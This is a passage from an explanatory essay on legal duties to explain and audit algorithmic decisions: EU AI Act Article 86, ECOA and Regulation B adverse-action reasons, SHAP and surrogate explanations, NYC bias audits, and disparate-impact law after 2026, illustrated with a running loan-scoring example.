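Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* contains a second right to an explanation. When an organisation uses a high-risk AI system in a decision that significantly affects someone, that person can ask the organisation for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision. Leaseurope, a trade association for leasing companies, notes that systems for assessing people's creditworthiness count as high-risk.

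The first part requires a general account, such as "the network scores every application, and a loan officer reviews scores between 0.55 and 0.65", which can be given without a surrogate. The second part concerns the individual decision, and naming income would misstate the decision's main element. Unlike the GDPR right, Article 86 also covers decisions that a person makes based on a system's output. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so it will probably matter most when a loan officer makes the final decision.

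The date from which a bank must comply is less clear, but the right to an explanation appears to apply already. Future of Life Institute's *Article 86* gives the original date, 2 August 2026. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, but the text in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) leaves Article 86 unchanged, and Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that the amendment also kept the general starting date.

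But the amendment postponed the rules that classify credit scoring as high-risk until 2 December 2027, so a bank could argue that Article 86 does not apply to its credit scoring until then. It could also cite an exemption for high-risk systems already in use before that date. The Act applies to operators of those systems only once they significantly change the design, with separate rules for public authorities. A bank that installs its network in 2026 and leaves the design alone might therefore never owe anyone an Article 86 explanation. The exemption does not define a significant change, so applicants and banks could disagree about whether retraining on new data counts as one.

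The amendment does make it easier to look for bias, because it lets organisations use sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct certain biases, subject to safeguards. They must first establish that other data, including synthetic data, would not be good enough. A bank that merely uses a system is allowed but not required to use sensitive data in this way, so a European applicant cannot use the amendment to make the bank measure the gap between ethnic groups.

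### Specific reasons under American credit law

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires American lenders to give refused applicants specific reasons, either automatically or on request. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires these to be the principal reasons for the refusal. Telling applicants that they failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough.

The official commentary on Regulation B further requires that the reasons accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored. A lender using a scoring system cannot omit a principal reason, even if the applicant will not see how it relates to creditworthiness. The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so a single word could be enough if it accurately names the factor.

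The surrogate's answer clearly fails because the network never scored income. A lender could easily make this mistake because Regulation B's sample refusal form lists insufficient income as a reason but does not list living in the wrong district. Under the commentary, ticking the closest reason on the form does not satisfy the rule if the lender used a different factor.

The commentary also describes acceptable ways to select reasons, such as finding the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below the average for all applicants. In the loan example, this method selects the district, which is 0.165 below average. Income is exactly average because it earns no points either way.

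For a score that adds up points, this comparison gives the same numbers as interventional SHAP, which varies each input independently. Conditional SHAP could attribute part of a refusal to income only because people in the district earn less. A lender that used this method to write refusal letters could name a factor that its network never scored, which the commentary forbids.

It is less clear how these methods apply to a network whose features interact, because no feature then has a fixed number of points. The commentary allows any method with substantially similar results, but gives no way to judge similarity when there are no points to compare. A lender also cannot assume that SHAP is always safe, because it can assign zero to a feature even when changing that feature would have reversed the decision.

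The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for these rules, had addressed complex models in two circulars. In 2022, it said that a lender could not use an algorithm if its complexity prevented the lender from giving accurate reasons. It added in a footnote that post-hoc explanations are approximations and that lenders must be able to validate them. In 2023, it warned lenders not to rely on the sample form when the reasons listed there did not match the real ones.

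The CFPB withdrew both circulars in May 2025, along with dozens of other documents. Its notice, *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), says the withdrawal is "not necessarily final" but that the agency should not rely on the documents while it reviews them. In the notice, the CFPB objects to the burden of guidance in general and does not argue that either circular misread the law.

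The duty itself remains, because it comes from the Act and Regulation B. When the CFPB amended the regulation in *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), it did not change the section on refusal notices. But lenders no longer have the agency's explicit statement that they must validate a surrogate before using it to explain a refusal. A court could still reach the same conclusion from the requirement of accuracy. However, the CFPB has announced that it is reducing its enforcement, so more may depend on applicants who sue, and an applicant who believes that her income was the problem has little reason to sue.

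### Bias audits in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, addresses how a tool treats groups rather than the reasons for individual decisions. An employer may use an automated tool to screen candidates for hiring or promotion only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates which qualifications and characteristics the tool assesses.

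The auditor uses each group's selection rate to calculate impact ratios like those in the FairAware dashboard. The law requires ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, but it sets no minimum ratio.

Local Law 144 does not apply to loans, but the same calculation is easy to do for the bank's network. The network approves everyone outside the penalised district, which is 30% of group A = 0 and 80% of group A = 1. The impact ratio is therefore 0.30 / 0.80 = 0.375, whatever reason the bank gives for its refusals. An audit would reveal the disparity that the false explanation conceals, but it would not tell the applicant why the bank refused her.

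The ratio must describe the tool itself, so an auditor cannot calculate it from a surrogate. The earlier surrogate with 95% fidelity would have had a perfect ratio of 1, while the network it approximated had a ratio of 0.20 / 0.70, or 0.29.

The audit can miss a disparity in who gets an interview. If a tool gives scores and leaves the choice to the employer, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Suppose that 100 men and 100 women apply and that 50 of each score above the median, so the ratio of the two shares is 1. The employer interviews the top 20, who are 18 men and two women. The interview rate is 2% for women and 18% for men, a ratio of 0.11.

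### Disparate impact in lending after 2026

An applicant who learns about the postcode may want to challenge it as discrimination. For decades, Regulation B recognised both disparate treatment and disparate impact, in which a neutral rule has unequal results. The CFPB removed disparate impact, which the regulation called the "effects test", effective 21 July 2026.

The CFPB argues that ECOA forbids discrimination "on the basis of" race and other characteristics but contains no wording about effects. The Supreme Court relied on such wording, including "otherwise make unavailable" in the Fair Housing Act, when it allowed disparate-impact claims under other laws. Opponents reply that a Senate report on the 1976 version of ECOA said courts and agencies could consider the effects of a lender's practices. The Court's Fair Housing Act decision also helps them, because it allowed disparate-impact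 claims under a second section of that law, which covers home lending and has no wording about effects. The CFPB answers that the Court barely explained that part of its decision.

The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations have sued to overturn the change. According to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), they did not ask for an injunction to suspend it, and the last written arguments are due on 12 January 2027. The law firm Greenberg Traurig thinks it is unclear whether courts will accept the CFPB's interpretation.

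For now, the applicant can still bring a disparate-impact claim under the Fair Housing Act if she applied for a mortgage. If she applied for a car loan, Regulation B no longer supports such a claim, although a state law might.

### Where causal effects and legal categories part

The direct effect of ethnic group looks like disparate treatment, and the indirect effect looks like disparate impact. The comparison works in the simplest case, where the network takes ethnic group as an input and adds 5 points for one group. That is a direct effect, and under Regulation B's commentary, age is the only protected characteristic that a statistical scoring system may use.

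The comparison does not hold when a lender uses a proxy on purpose. Suppose two banks have identical networks that penalise the same district, but one bank included postcode because it helped to predict repayment and the other included it to keep an ethnic group out. Any decomposition would give the same result for both networks and find no direct effect, yet the second bank has committed disparate treatment. The CFPB's 2026 rule still prohibits neutral criteria that act as proxies if the lender designed or applied them intending to favour or disadvantage a group. A court would need the banks' emails and meeting notes to distinguish the two cases.

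In European law, too, direct discrimination can depend on more than the inputs. The 2015 case *CHEZ* concerned a Bulgarian electricity company that had placed meters out of reach, about six metres up, in a mainly Roma district. The Court of Justice held that this would be direct discrimination if the company had adopted or kept the practice for reasons related to the residents' ethnic origin. Otherwise, it could still be indirect discrimination. A penalty on a postcode could therefore count as direct discrimination in a European court even if it appears as an indirect or spurious effect in a causal diagram.

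Disparate impact differs from the indirect effect because it concerns a different intervention. To measure the indirect effect, an analyst asks what would happen if the applicant's ethnic group had been different and this had changed her district. In a disparate-impact case, the claimant has to show that the lender's policy caused the disparity, so the relevant change is to the policy. If the bank removed the district penalty from its network, everyone would score 0.8 and the 50-point gap in approvals would disappear, whether the gap is indirect or spurious.

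This lets a court find that the penalty causes the gap without deciding which causal diagram of society is right. The court would still have to consider the bank's defence of business necessity and whether a less discriminatory policy would serve the bank as well. A real bank would retrain its network after removing postcode, and the new network might rely on another proxy.

Courts also hear claims from individuals, while a decomposition usually reports averages. At the start-up whose biases against young women and older men cancelled out, the average would show no bias, but a young woman rejected because of her sex would still have a claim. An outsider using incomplete records, like those in the analyses of COMPAS, could make the opposite mistake and find a direct effect where there is none. A court need not rely on such an estimate if it can order the bank to rerun the network with only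 the ethnic group changed.
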